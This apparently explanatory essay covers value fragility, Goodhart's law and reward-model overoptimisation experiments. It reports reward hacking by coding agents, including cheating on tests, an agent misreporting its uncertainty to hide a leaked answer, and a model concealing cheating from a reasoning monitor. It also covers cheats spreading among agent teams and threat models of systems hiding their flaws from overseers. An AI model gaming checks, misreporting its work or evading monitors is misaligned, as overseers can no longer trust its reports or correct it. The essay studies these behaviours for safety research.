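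Yudkowsky has sometimes made the broader claim too. Joe Carlsmith's essay *An even deeper atheism* quotes him as saying that if you had an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and began to mutate it, the value of the result would fall off rapidly. This is plausible for random changes to a short computer program, since most of them would break it. It is less clear that training makes errors of that kind.

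In an earlier post, Grace also asked how quickly AI systems would gain influence compared with how quickly people could correct them. Laws and social pressure already partly restrain companies and political movements whose aims differ from most people's. An imperfect goal is much more dangerous if one system takes over suddenly and nobody can change it afterwards.

Turner reviewed that discussion and concluded that people were arguing about an incomplete question. He treats value fragility as a measure of how much worse people would find the result if the goals of whoever controls events were altered, given a starting situation and a description of how events unfold from it. The answer depends on which alteration is made and on how events unfold. An expected-utility maximiser with a flawed goal might do terrible damage, while a quantiliser, which picks at random from the best-scoring fraction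 of ordinary actions, might do little with the same goal. Two people can therefore agree about human values but disagree about whether those values are fragile, because one imagines a single all-powerful machine and the other imagines many limited ones.

Wentworth preferred to ask which changes count as small. Two futures may seem similar to a person but very different according to the concepts a neural network uses, or the other way round. He and Turner also discussed limits on what a system can change. Suppose an agent in a hospital is slightly wrong about the right dose of anaesthetic and the right colour for the walls. Patients may die if it controls the dose, but neither error matters much if it can only repaint the walls. How accurate a goal must be therefore depends on what the system can do.

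### The most face-like face

Grace compares human values with human faces. Faces are "fragile" in Yudkowsky's sense, because a face with no nose doesn't look like a normal face. A child drawing from memory might forget the nose, just as someone listing human values from memory might forget boredom. But image generators hardly ever make this mistake, and Grace found almost no obviously deformed faces on a website of generated ones. She thinks that if AI systems learned values as well as they have learned faces, they might act on her values better than she does.

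Nate Soares of MIRI replied that he would be impressed when the image a system considers *maximally* face-like looked human. His reply led to a long argument in the comments, partly because commenters had different parts of an image generator in mind.

The website's generator, which turns random numbers into images, was trained together with a second network, called a *discriminator*, which scores how real each image looks. Soares was asking about the image that gets the highest score, and several people expected a search for it to produce something grotesque. One commenter fed the generator zeros instead of random numbers and got an ordinary face. Zeros give the image at the centre of the generator's range, which is the most typical face but not necessarily the highest-scoring one.

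Suppose a network scores a million images and is badly wrong about only ten, to which it gives the highest scores. If you pick an image at random, you have a one in 100,000 chance of getting one of the ten. If you search for the highest score, you will get one every time. The network has learned faces almost perfectly, but it is useless for finding the best one. This is the same problem as the thin spike in the theorems about proxies.

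*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) reports a complete search for the highest score in a very small case. The researchers used ten reward models to score every possible one-token answer to a question (a *token* is a word or part of a word). They stopped at one token because the number of possible answers grows so quickly with length. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 100,000 one-token answers but 10 billion two-token answers. Nobody could check every possible plan for running a power grid in this way.

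Grace's defenders answered that a sensible system wouldn't search for the highest score. Some image generators combine a model of what images normally look like with a scorer that pushes the result towards what the user asked for. The model of normal images stops the scorer from producing nonsense. An AI system could plan in a similar way, choosing good plans from among plausible ones. Turner has likewise argued that the problem comes from designing a system to look for whatever a grader scores most highly, and that alignment doesn't require this.

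One commenter objected that this approach gives up some quality to stay close to what is typical. Little is lost with faces, because they are common in the training data. But a very good future may look nothing like the past, and a system that sticks to familiar plans might never reach it. The commenter predicted that a generator trained on every kind of image except faces would produce nightmarish faces if a scorer pushed it towards them, but did not report trying it.

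Another difference is that humans can judge almost perfectly whether something is a face, so they can easily correct a face generator, but they are much worse at judging whether a complicated plan will turn out well. A system trained on their judgements of plans may learn to produce ones that look good to them, including some that are awful.

The comparison with faces therefore supports Grace on one point, that a system trained on plenty of examples is unlikely to omit something as basic as boredom. Whether its version of human values is good enough depends on whether people use it to recognise ordinary good outcomes or to search for the best possible one.

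### Knowing and caring

When language models became good at answering moral questions, people asked whether MIRI's researchers should become more optimistic. Barnett thought they should. He distinguished two tasks: producing a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would, and making an AI system care about doing what the function recommends. He argued that MIRI had expected both to be hard, and that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, was well on the way to completing the first.

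Barnett argued that anyone could describe an outcome to GPT-4, ask whether it was good, and usually get a sensible answer. This goes further than saying that GPT-4 understood human values, because a system could understand them and still lie or say nothing. Developers could in principle use GPT-4's answers as the function. GPT-4 also tended to do what its users meant, even when they had literally said something else.

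The usual reply was that MIRI had never doubted that an advanced AI system would understand people, and that the hard part was making it care. MIRI's agenda notes that people know natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable only for the sake of reproduction, but don't conclude that contraceptives are abhorrent. An AI system might similarly know exactly what its developers had hoped for and not be motivated by it.

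Barnett accepted that GPT-4's answers did not show that it cared, but he produced evidence that MIRI had also worried about the other task. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from the film *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares said the broom's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. The broom in that story fails because its instructions are wrong, even though it cares very much about following them.

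In 2010, someone suggested that controlling the Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence, and Yudkowsky called this "well said". Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, later acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become so good with language so early.

Barnett's case is fairly strong as history, but weaker as evidence that the first task is nearly complete. One reviewer replied that a goal has to be more accurate as the system pursuing it becomes more powerful, and that ordinary human judgement would not be enough. Barnett thought this standard unreasonable, because Yudkowsky's own burning-building example requires only the judgements that you would make. But a powerful system searching for the highest score could find outcomes that you have never had to judge.

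The standard also depends on what people want the system to achieve. Yudkowsky has since said that he isn't asking for a perfect match with human values, or even for certainty that a system won't kill everyone. He thinks current techniques are not on course to meet even a much lower standard, which is that the system isn't almost certain to kill everyone. A system needs very little moral knowledge to realise that people would object to being killed, so if it killed them anyway, ignorance would be an unlikely explanation.

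A system that is willing to ask people what they want could also manage with less understanding of their values. In another discussion, two researchers considered a system that already wanted to help. One argued that a good personal assistant doesn't need a complete theory of the employer's values, because it can explain the options and let the employer choose when a decision is unclear. The other doubted this would always work, because the employer may not know what they want, and other people's AI systems may be sending them arguments designed to persuade rather than inform. The first expected a competent assistant could warn the employer that an argument was one-sided.

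Grace also concedes that her argument fails if training produces a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the values its developers want. Its real values might be nothing like the developers' values, even if it gave very good answers.

### How reliable are the answers?

Language models have improved a great deal since 2023, and researchers have tested their moral judgements. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) used the Moral Machine, a survey that collected 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries about whom a driverless car should save in an unavoidable accident. Larger models matched people's average preferences better, and the improvement followed a regular mathematical pattern. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises research showing that people can find models' moral advice at least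 as good as a professional ethicist's.

These results concern averages, and a model can match an average while misrepresenting how much people disagree. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that models' answers to the Moral Machine dilemmas are exaggerated and almost deterministic, while people's answers are more mixed. If 60% of people would save one group and 40% the other, a model that always picks the first group matches the majority but leaves out the 40% who disagree.

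*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) similarly found that ten models made almost identical choices across 3,000 everyday dilemmas, with correlations between 0.99 and 1, while people's choices varied widely. The models ranked values by importance in much the same order as people did. For both models and people, though, professed values were only weakly related to choices.

Language also matters. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) compared models' decisions in several languages with the values of native speakers and found only sparse and inconsistent links between the two.

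Irrelevant details can also change a model's verdict. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports that adding unrelated emotional pictures and stories to moral questions shifted models' judgements by 30% or more in some cases, even when the right answer was clear. Psychologists have reported that the smell of cinnamon rolls affects people's moral judgements, so models may not be unusual. But human judges don't normally have to deal with an optimiser that can try millions of irrelevant details to find ones that change their verdicts.

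Training can reduce one such weakness and leave others in place or make them worse. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), researchers rewarded a model for its moral arguments, using the model's own scores. When they reversed the order of the options, the model changed its verdict on 14.3% of difficult dilemmas before training and 6.6% after. But it accepted the user's framing of a problem more often, in 7.5% of cases, up from 5.2%. It also sided with whoever was telling the story about as often as before, even when each party to a dispute gave their own account.

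This evidence largely supports Barnett's claim that models know what people generally value. It also shows how a planning system could get a better verdict on its plans without improving them. If it could choose how to describe the plans to the model judging them, it could add a touching story or frame the question favourably. A more powerful planner would presumably be better at finding persuasive descriptions.

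### Would other people's values be safe?

People disagree about what matters, and not only because some of them are misinformed, though the discussion so far has treated "human values" as a single thing. Armstrong and Mindermann collected examples of disagreement about what counts as rational. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In a study of a well-known gambling puzzle, people disagreed about the rational choice, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of the questions can affect what people say they value.

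Grace finds the variation in human values reassuring. If people would still have somewhat different values after long reflection, then human values cover a range, and an AI system whose values fell within it would be no worse, on average, than another person in charge of the future. The range may be wider still if it includes the values of everyone who behaves acceptably because of laws and incentives, though these would probably restrain a very capable system less.

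Carlsmith raises the possibility that if pursuing slightly different values to the extreme leaves almost nothing of worth, then other people's values are dangerous too. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with a future that repeated the best experience for ever, or with perfect experiences inside a simulation. Either future would be nearly worthless by Yudkowsky's standards.

People with very similar outlooks can also want opposite things in extreme cases. Classical utilitarians want to maximise happiness minus suffering, while negative utilitarians care above all about preventing suffering. They agree about most everyday questions, but given unlimited power, a classical utilitarian might fill the universe with bliss and a negative utilitarian might empty it. Carlsmith extends this logic to someone who can't trust their own future self, because reading a book or having indigestion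 might slightly change their values.

Neither Yudkowsky nor Carlsmith holds this view. Carlsmith thinks a great many people would do far better than a paperclip maximiser. People usually avoid the conclusion by saying that humans would come to agree if they reflected for long enough, but Carlsmith calls this a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". Humans do share bodies, genes and ways of growing up that AI systems lack, but nobody has shown that this makes them similar enough. Anyone who would trust most people with the future therefore has to explain which differences in values are harmless, and that explanation may apply to some AI systems as well.

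Experience of living with other people doesn't settle the matter, because nobody has ever had that much power. Two researchers discussed what would happen if a friend whose values you broadly trusted became ten times as intelligent. One expected the world to be worse off, because people's mistakes do limited damage when the people making them are fairly ineffective. This researcher pointed to dictators' plans that seemed well meant but turned out disastrously, such as Stalin's collectivisation of farms. The other did not share this intuition and said they would probably doubt that such dictators had meant well. The first researcher admitted that the comparison is imperfect, because the friend would also be better at foreseeing what their plans would do.

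## What happens when real AI systems are optimised harder?

Whether a proxy remains a good guide to the true objective under strong optimisation depends on its errors, which developers usually can't measure in advance. But they can test for Goodhart's law by optimising the proxy and recording a separate measure of the true objective, which they don't optimise. The test shows Goodhart's law if the proxy score keeps rising while the other score falls.

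### The 2022 experiment

Developers commonly train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, and then train a language model to get high scores from it. To check directly whether people prefer the higher-scoring answers, they would have to collect new human ratings at every level of optimisation, which is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI avoided this expense by using a large reward model in place of people. They kept this "gold" model fixed and treated its scores as the true objective.

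The researchers used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better. They then trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on most of these labels. The gold model had 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion.

They optimised a language model's answers against each proxy in two ways, reinforcement learning and *best-of-n selection*. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers to the same question and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. A larger n means stronger optimisation, although the language model itself doesn't change.

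As a measure of strength, they used the distance between the optimised answers and the model's usual ones. This distance, the *KL divergence*, is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For best-of-n selection, it is:

KL = ln n − (n − 1) ÷ n

This gives 0 for a single answer, 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10.0 for 60,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold scores well:

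- Best-of-n selection: gold score = d × (a − b × d)
- Reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × ln d)

The scores are in standard deviations above the average unoptimised answer. The constant a describes the early gains and b the later losses, and both can vary with the proxy and the method. If a were 1 and b were 0.2, choosing the best of 10 answers would raise the gold score by 0.90, the best of 1,000 would raise it by 1.25, and the best of 60,000 by only 1.16. Under the first formula, the gain peaks at a certain KL divergence and falls to zero at four times that divergence.

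Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial and error, but the one for best-of-n selection also predicted new results. They chose it after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it still fit when they tested it with up to 60,000.

Larger proxies had smaller values of b and allowed higher gold scores. More training data helped too, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

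The gold score peaked at almost the same distance for a language model with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. If more capable systems exploited a faulty proxy faster, the larger model's gold score should have peaked earlier. This is some evidence against a simple link between capability and harm, but it comes from only two sizes of model, both very weak by present standards.

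The experiment also shows how hard it is to measure optimisation on a common scale. Reinforcement learning moved the answers much further than best-of-n selection did for the same improvement, so the same KL divergence did not reflect the same amount of optimisation in both methods. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them by proxy score.

The biggest limitation is that the gold model was an imperfect imitation of human judgement, so the experiment measured how far the proxies departed from the gold model, not how far either departed from what people wanted. The gold model and the proxies also had the same basic design, and the experiment would not have revealed any mistakes they shared.

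### How general is the curve?

The same rise and fall occurs in some newer methods that train a language model directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the true objective and found that the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods. A quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the results support the general shape more than the exact formula.

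Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models and focused on the amount of feedback. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained each proxy on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then selected from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions.

They also proved a limit on the possible gain in a simplified model, in which the true values of different answers are independent and normally distributed:

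gain ≤ s × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

Here, s is the standard deviation of the true values, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. If p is 1% and K is large, 300,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 4.2 standard deviations. Ten times as many comparisons raise this limit only to 4.7.

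In the experiments, the best gold score grew roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of M, as the theory predicted. For the smallest proxy, the plain logarithm fitted almost as well. Either way, returns diminish quickly, so developers who want to optimise much harder need far more feedback. Aouad and colleagues found the best gold score by checking which number of answers worked best, which developers can't do unless they already have a measure of the true objective.

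Optimising a faulty proxy harder need not make the true score rise and then fall, as the theorems about proxy errors imply. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount. This error does no harm because the proxy still ranks the answers perfectly. With other errors, the true score can fall and then recover.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a case with very little sign of an early benefit. The researchers trained a model to answer legal questions and compared its answers with the correct ones, so they didn't need a gold model. The proxy score rose during training, but accuracy on 320 new questions fell by 43 percentage points. The model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and improved on only four. Its answers became 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon.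 On a smaller set of questions, accuracy had already dropped from 50% to 33% between the 15th and 45th of 476 training steps. The proxy had almost no correlation with accuracy during training, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when a good proxy is optimised.

Larger proxies aren't always safer either, so a developer can't assume that using one will fix the problem. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight publicly available reward models on pairs consisting of a good answer and one designed to exploit the reward model. The models preferred the good answer between 68% and 84% of the time. One with 20 billion parameters did worse on most types of exploit than several much smaller ones. These models came from different developers and had different training data, whereas the 2022 experiment varied size while keeping the data the same.

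Developers can also retrain the proxy during optimisation. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total distance into k rounds, with a new proxy for each, would add b × d × ln k to the gold score if a and b stayed constant. Going from one round to two would help as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes research in which repeated retraining slowed the damage, but with smaller gains each time. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), retraining corrected a proxy that had learned only from an expert model's numerical scores, but in every round the language model over-optimised the new version within 200 steps. A proxy that had also learned from the expert's written comments was less prone to over-optimisation.

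The experiments that optimise hard mostly use a model as the judge, so they leave open what happens when people supply the true objective. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used sets of summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated. They estimated the relationship between a proxy and the ratings on 30% of the items, then predicted how much the ratings of the rest would improve under stronger selection. Their predictions beat those of several simpler methods. But they tested only very gentle optimisation, up to a KL divergence of 0.10, and choosing the better of two answers already gives 0.19. They say their method cannot predict a collapse under strong optimisation.

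### Cheating on programming tasks

Programming offers a more direct check, because researchers can read a program and see whether it solves the problem. Developers often reward a model when its program passes automatic tests. The tests are a proxy for working software, and *reward hacking* means passing them without solving the problem.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model had cheated in 30.4% of its attempts at a set of tasks called RE-Bench, but in only 0.7% of its attempts at another set, HCAST. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) repeats these figures and mentions one possible explanation, that o3 could see how the scoring worked in RE-Bench.

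To learn whether training causes cheating, you need to compare models that differ mainly in their training. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of tests for cheating, gives one such comparison. The Chinese company DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to its V3 model. On one set of tasks, V3 exploited flaws 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero 13.9%. You would expect this if optimising against imperfect rewards teaches models to exploit them, but it is only one pair of models on one test. *EvalSafetyGap* warns against combining rates from different tests or inferring from them that larger models cheat more.

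It can be difficult to tell whether a model has cheated or made a lucky mistake. ImpossibleBench, which Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini published in 2025, avoids this problem by making honest success impossible. They changed the tests for ordinary programming problems to contradict the instructions. A correct program must fail at least one test, so any program that passes them all has exploited the tests. This makes cheating easy to count, but the situation is artificial, and a high cheating rate on impossible tasks doesn't measure how often a model cheats when it could succeed honestly.

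Some models look for shortcuts even when none exist. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave recent models 20 difficult tasks from three large software projects, with three attempts at each. Gui cut off the network and removed any later versions of the software that might contain the answer. Nearly every model still searched for the answer at some point, mostly on the hardest tasks and typically after an honest attempt had stalled. Some recognised that they were being tested and kept searching.

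Gui believes the models learned this habit in training environments where the answers were available by accident. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't compare models with and without such training. Gui also picked tasks hard enough to provoke cheating, and counted some actions, such as checking which software was installed, that an honest programmer might take for other reasons.

### Rates in successive models

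Luo and colleagues, who work at the AI company Scale AI, examined 3,810 successful attempts at tasks from five test collections. Language models judged whether each success was genuine, and a second judge tried to overturn the first verdict. The researchers called something reward hacking only if there was evidence that the model had deliberately used an illegitimate method to affect its grade. The largest changes occurred in a collection of software repairs called SWE-Bench Pro:

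| Developer | Earlier model | Later model | Latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7: 24% | Claude Fable 5: 73% | Claude Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

Each figure is the share of tasks with at least one confirmed case of cheating, among tasks that all the compared models passed. The rise fits the prediction that more capable models find more loopholes, but the fall doesn't, at least if capability is all that matters.

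The fall in cheating may look slightly larger than it was, because a model that stops cheating may fail the task and so drop out of the count. This explains little of the fall, since Fable 5 had cheated on 67% of the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed. A more serious problem is that the models didn't all have the same access to the internet or to the projects' stored history, and most of the fall was in one type of cheating, finding the official solution in that history. Luo and colleagues therefore don't conclude that the newest models are better aligned.

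There is also a less reassuring explanation for low rates. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same way. METR was estimating the model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model can complete half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure reliable.

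METR found the open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. METR said it might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Secure AI Now's newsletter article *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* describes a case from METR's work that makes this concern seem realistic, in which an AI agent that had accidentally seen the right answer overstated its uncertainty so that its result wouldn't look "implausibly tight". The article also reports METR's finding that 16% of successful attempts at its hardest tasks involved cheating.

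### What cheating leads to

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of how learning to cheat affects a model's other behaviour. They trained models by reinforcement learning on tasks with exploitable rewards. Under some conditions, the models that learned reward hacking also deceived people, pretended to share their developers' aims, and took actions resembling sabotage. Reward hacking therefore doesn't inevitably lead to such behaviour, but if it does so in ordinary training, shortcuts that look harmless on tests could cause harm beyond them.

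Cheating can also spread without any further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with problems from ImpossibleBench. The instructions always forbade cheating and allowed the agents to stop and report a faulty test. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any of their teammates' work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When agents working alone read this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Only 4 of 68 agents in a team cheated when they had neither this sentence nor any previous work to look at.

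Agents cheated 94% of the time after seeing the system accept a teammate's cheat, compared with 4% after seeing only honest work. Rejecting cheats only partly prevented this. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated. The rejected code still showed them how to pass the test.

Vaid also placed a cheating agent in each of several networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the work of six neighbours. The share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. Warnings from honest agents kept the share at 12%, but were much less effective once the system had marked a cheat as accepted.

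The habit didn't always last. In the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a second problem (70%) than agents that hadn't (32%). But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference almost disappeared, and in the large networks all 3,055 agents obeyed the rule on the second problem. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

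These experiments show that a model's cheating rate depends on what it has just read, so a low rate in isolated tests is weak evidence about how it will behave in a team. Vaid left the models' parameters unchanged, so the experiments didn't optimise any model harder. They also don't show how often cheating would start and spread in ordinary work, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test.

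### A small version of the disaster, or ordinary bugs?

People who fear powerful optimisers can see these results as a small-scale version of the mechanism they predict. Developers reward an imperfect measure, and with stronger training the system exploits the measure's flaws at the expense of the true objective. On this reading, the damage has been minor only because the systems have had little power. The forum post *Your AIs don't do what you want* argues that the harm "is small because the work we currently hand these models is small". Marklund and colleagues accept that most known examples are benign. Their theory predicts catastrophe only for highly capable systems, since a system acting at random would rarely achieve anything, good or bad.

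That makes the theory hard to test with present systems. It predicts minor harm now and catastrophe later, so its predictions so far match those of a theory that predicts only minor harm.

Reward hacking can also be read as an ordinary engineering fault, which developers fix once they notice it. The low rates for the latest models, the behaviour of Claude Opus 5.5 and some attempts to repair the tests support this reading. Luo and colleagues describe a project in which one program looked for exploits and another blocked them, which cut the success rate of attacks on one test collection from 62% to 0%.

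Yet repairs can fail in ways that are easy to miss. In one of their own repairs, Luo and colleagues blocked the route a model had used to reach a hidden answer, and the original exploit no longer worked. But another copy of the answer remained, and one of seven new attempts found it. After they removed that copy too, four further attempts didn't reach the answer. This was a single task, and the researchers knew exactly what they were trying to hide.

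Punishing the cheating developers can see may also teach models to hide it. Vaid describes a 2025 experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues, who used a monitor to read a model's written reasoning and detect plans to cheat. When they made the monitor's verdict part of the reward and optimised strongly, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intentions, so counting only detected cases would have made the problem seem to be going away.

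An experiment could separate the two readings by varying the amount of training while keeping the model, tasks and access to information the same. An outside team would plant several loopholes without telling the developers and keep a separate measure of how well the model did the real work. The developers would train copies of the model for different lengths of time and fix any loopholes they found.

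If reward hacking is an ordinary fault, these repairs should make the model less likely to exploit loopholes the developers haven't found, and longer training should keep improving the real work. If reward hacking is the predicted mechanism, longer training should increase the use of the remaining loopholes, and the quality of the real work should eventually fall. The most worrying result would be a decline in both detected cheating and the quality of the real work.

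## Must a powerful optimiser be treated like an adversary?

A language model that cheats on a programming test has read the instructions, but optimisation can also break its designers' assumptions when nothing in the system understands anything. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an experiment in which transistors connected by trial and error formed a radio, though nobody had asked for one.

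### A circuit that became a radio

Paul Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times a second. Engineers normally set the rate with a capacitor, but large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip, so he used ten transistors and no capacitors. A computer connected physical transistors on a board in various ways, measured each circuit's output, and bred new circuits from the ones that scored highest.

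At first, Layzell rewarded only the frequency and strength of the oscillation. This didn't work, because transistors connected at random hardly ever oscillate. To get the process started, he also rewarded a strong output that was only noise.

Ten of the 20 runs produced true oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their signals were weak and that the frequency jumped about. These circuits seem to have amplified radio waves from computers in the laboratory, with metal tracks on the circuit board acting as the aerial. The score depended on 20 measurements taken over two thousandths of a second, and the radio waves were steady enough over that time to produce a good score.

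The scoring relied on the unstated assumption that a steady signal at the output must come from the circuit itself. An engineer designing an oscillator by hand could safely assume this, because they would not build an aerial by accident. The assumption failed because the search tried arrangements no engineer would consider and kept whatever scored well.

Other circuits depended on their surroundings in ways just as hard to foresee. Some worked only while the oscilloscope was plugged in, because current flowed through it. Others stopped oscillating when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Nothing in the laboratory was trying to fool Layzell, so strong optimisation can break weak assumptions even when there is no adversary.

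### Ordinary paranoia and the security mindset

Yudkowsky's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (MIRI, 2017) is a fictional conversation in which a security expert explains why secure software is so hard to write. The expert imagines a program that accepts a kilobyte of input, which allows about 10²⁴⁰⁰ inputs, and that misbehaves on 10¹⁰⁰ of them. If you tried a billion random inputs a second, you wouldn't hit one of these before the end of the universe. But somebody who understood the program might be able to work one out.

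The other character concludes that the problem is having an opponent who may be cleverer than you. The expert calls this almost right, but says that what matters "isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part". Something is selecting for unusual states, so they no longer occur only by accident.

The term "security mindset" comes from the security writer Bruce Schneier. Yudkowsky divides the mindset into two skills. The easier one, *ordinary paranoia*, is imagining attacks and blocking them. The harder one is finding the assumptions that a system's safety depends on and redesigning the system to need fewer of them.

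Suppose a website has to check passwords. An ordinarily paranoid programmer imagines a thief reading the password file, so they encrypt the file and hide the key elsewhere. Hiding seven keys would add little, since a thief who can read one hidden file can probably read the others. A better solution is to store only a *hash* of each password, the result of a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. When a user types a password, the site repeats the calculation and compares the results. It then matters much less if a thief reads the file, although the thief could still guess a password such as "password".

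Yudkowsky applies the same approach to AI. Developers could make a system pause after a certain amount of improvement until somebody has checked it, instead of assuming that it can't become dangerously capable overnight while nobody is watching, or arguing about how likely that is. They could also require it to get permission before using any new ability, which is safer than relying on an operator to notice a dangerous one and forbid it in time.

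Yudkowsky's strictest rule is that an AI system should never run a search that would hurt people if it succeeded. If a system would do terrible things with unlimited power, its developers are relying on its weakness, and he thinks they should build a different system.

This is good advice where someone can follow it. A programmer can state exactly what a password checker should do, and the hash removes a specific assumption. Layzell could have shielded his circuits from radio waves, but that would have done nothing about the oscilloscope or the soldering iron. For AI systems, nobody has an equivalent of the hash that would let developers stop worrying about errors in the system's goal.

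### How a search changes the odds

Scott Garrabrant's *Optimization Amplifies* (2018) makes a similar argument using probabilities. A number drawn from a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 exceeds 4 about once in 32,000 draws. But the largest of 100,000 such numbers exceeds 4 about 96% of the time.

Strong optimisation can also make a tiny change to the target matter a great deal. In another of Garrabrant's examples, you draw random numbers between 0 and 1 and keep the one furthest from 0.499. With ten draws, the number you keep will be in the upper half about 51% of the time. If you keep the one furthest from 0.501 instead, this falls to about 49%. With 10,000 draws, the first rule will almost always give you a number very close to 1, and the second a number very close to 0.

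Tests showing that a system behaves well in 99.99% of cases are much less reassuring if something is selecting for the other 0.01%. Garrabrant stresses that this applies to any optimisation, adversarial or not.

But a search can't find something that doesn't exist. Garrabrant's post begins with the number 82,000, which can be written using only 0s and 1s in each of bases 2, 3, 4 and 5. At the time, nobody had found a number greater than 1 that also worked in base 6, and a rough probability argument suggested that there wasn't one. One reviewer objected that this example supports the opposite conclusion, because if there is no such number, a superintelligence won't find it either. Garrabrant says he would rather bet the world that no such number exists than accept a 1% chance of destroying the world.

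The expert in MIRI's dialogue likewise accepts that an attacker's intelligence is irrelevant if a program has no way to misbehave. The case for concern therefore requires evidence that AI systems have faults, as well as something that searches for them. There is plenty of evidence that present systems have faults. Go programs that play better than any human have lost to simple strategies that exploit gaps in their play, and people can make image classifiers fail by slightly altering a picture.

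### Should developers expect an enemy?

Ben Pace's *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* (2019) argues that developers of powerful AI will need to think about security even if no hacker attacks them, because the system they are building may search for flaws in their precautions. Pace compares such a system to a bridge that looks for its own weak points, hides them from the engineers, and waits until it can bring down every other bridge as well.

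He contrasts this with a remark by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who said that developers would have to be "rather incompetent" to have no way of adding to a system's objective when the system behaved badly. Pace thinks this approach is fine for ordinary faults. But if an intruder has broken into a government's computers, it may be too late to fix the flaw by the time anyone notices.

Seeing more of what a system is doing may not solve the problem. Pace imagines prisoners who do office work while secretly digging a tunnel in block 17. If the guards start watching block 17, the prisoners will do useful work there and dig in block 18 instead. The language model that learned to hide its cheating from Bowen Baker and colleagues' monitor did something similar, but it need not have plotted as the prisoners did. If training rewards versions of a model that cheat without alerting the monitor, those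 versions will become more common.

Rohin Shah replied to Pace that you need security against a powerful adversary, but that "we can try not to get to powerful adversarial optimization in the first place". He suggested several ways we might avoid it. Capable systems might turn out not to have explicit goals, or people might become more capable along with their AI systems, so that no system was far ahead of them. Developers could also solve the problem for a small increase in intelligence and use the resulting systems to help with the next increase. If all this looked too difficult, people could agree not to build the most dangerous systems.

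Shah also doubted that a useful AI system would ruthlessly pursue a simple goal, because it would need common sense to be useful. A system that is unsure exactly what its goal should be has a reason to avoid extreme outcomes, since most of them are good according to only a few possible goals.

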